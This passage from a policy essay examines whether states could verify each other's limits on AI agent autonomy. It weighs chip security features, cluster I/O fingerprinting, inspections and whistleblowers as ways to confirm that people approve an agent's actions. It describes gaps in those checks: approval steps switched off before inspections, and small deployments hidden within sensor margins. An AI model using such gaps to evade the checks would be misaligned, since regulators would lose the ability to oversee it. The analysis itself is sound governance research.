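Researchers have also studied how states could check each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI. Most of this work concerns training or computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines how to track specialised AI chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, either of which can run a small agent.

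*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed overview. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and identifies six "layers" of verification. Each layer is meant to provide largely separate assurance, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. The table lists these layers, along with two methods from other papers, and shows whether each could reveal how people supervise an agent.

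| Method | What it can show | Could it show how people supervise an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model and code the chips ran | Partly, if the approval gateway is also covered |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the declared work matches the real work | Only if approvals pass through the same machines |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | How much computing took place | No |
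| Whistleblowers | What staff have seen | Yes, if someone involved comes forward |
| Staff interviews | How staff describe their work | Yes, but they may lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can discover | Possibly, but other states may be unable to check it |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Which machines are there and how they are connected | Only if inspectors can also examine approvals and talk to approvers |
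| Recording a cluster's input and output | What entered and left the machines | It might confirm a disclosed tool call, but not an approval given elsewhere |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the last method as a source of raw evidence of how a cluster was used. Two rival states could use it without first agreeing on a processor that both trust. It is among the technical methods closest to what an inspector needs, because an agent's tool calls leave the cluster as output. But the service manager in Singapore approves charges on her phone, and her signature reaches the cluster in the United States only if the subsidiary sends it there.

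Monitoring is often designed to distinguish training from other uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to measure power, heat and network traffic, and would limit the connections between chips so that permitted use of a model looks different from prohibited training. If inspectors couldn't rule out prohibited activity, the operator would have to switch the chips off. As with Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements, inspectors couldn't use these checks to tell whether an agent waits for approval.

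Scale is another problem. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the lower end, 2,000 chips like the manufacturer's, running at 30% of capacity for 60 days, would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. An agent could place 2.6 billion orders with that much computing, at the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per order. A firm could therefore break an approval rule many thousands of times without coming near that amount of computing.

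Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error and that few people would know about them. Chip features and devices that read network data might still work for a tightly controlled frontier model. They also say that their methods could check a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but that a firm could break a rule about all of it with very little computing. An approval rule has the same problem as a rule about all the data, since one unapproved charge among 12,000 is a breach.

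Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective, arguing that signatures on tool calls would be central to a treaty because states could agree to recognise them across borders. Ansari considers permission rules for individual agents irrelevant to a treaty, since it can't sensibly configure each deployment. This goes too far, because although a treaty couldn't set up the subsidiary's gateway, it could define a common format for approval records and require each state to make them available to foreign inspectors.

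### Could states check each other's limits on autonomy?

Optimists think states could verify a great deal without revealing their secrets. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified and conclude that states could eventually have six useful layers of verification. Inspectors could have a jointly approved program analyse another state's data on a small, secure cluster that both sides trust, without reading the data themselves. For autonomy limits, the program could compare tool calls with signed approvals and report only how many restricted actions lacked one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace missing technology. The draft treaty cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock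 surveillance.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and Ansari says that complete verification and complete privacy generally conflict. The jointly approved program would also have only the records that a state gave it, so it couldn't detect an unapproved action that the state had left out. Nuclear inspectors can look for material that is difficult to hide, but an operator can switch off an approval step in seconds and turn it back on before inspectors arrive.

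Optimists about cross-border verification have a reasonable long-term case for commercial agents in large, declared data centres. A company could reveal the number of missing approvals without revealing its prices or customers, and the other state could compare some of the results with orders and payments in its own country. This would catch many errors and some deception, but probably not cheating that a company's own government helps with.

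The sceptics have the stronger case on military systems. Approval records could reveal when a commander authorised an attack, how quickly the chain of command works and what the military's sensors can detect. Even the number of approvals might be secret. Inspectors usually have no cooperative bank or customer whose records they could compare. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems, which their methods don't cover, may be enough for narrow military uses. The World Internet Conference excludes military AI from its assessment, and *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't assess conflicts over sovereignty.

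States could still verify some physical facts. An inspector could establish from the hardware that a weapon has no communication link after launch, which means nobody can approve its later choice of target. If it does have a link, a person could approve each attack, but the weapon might also be able to attack without approval.
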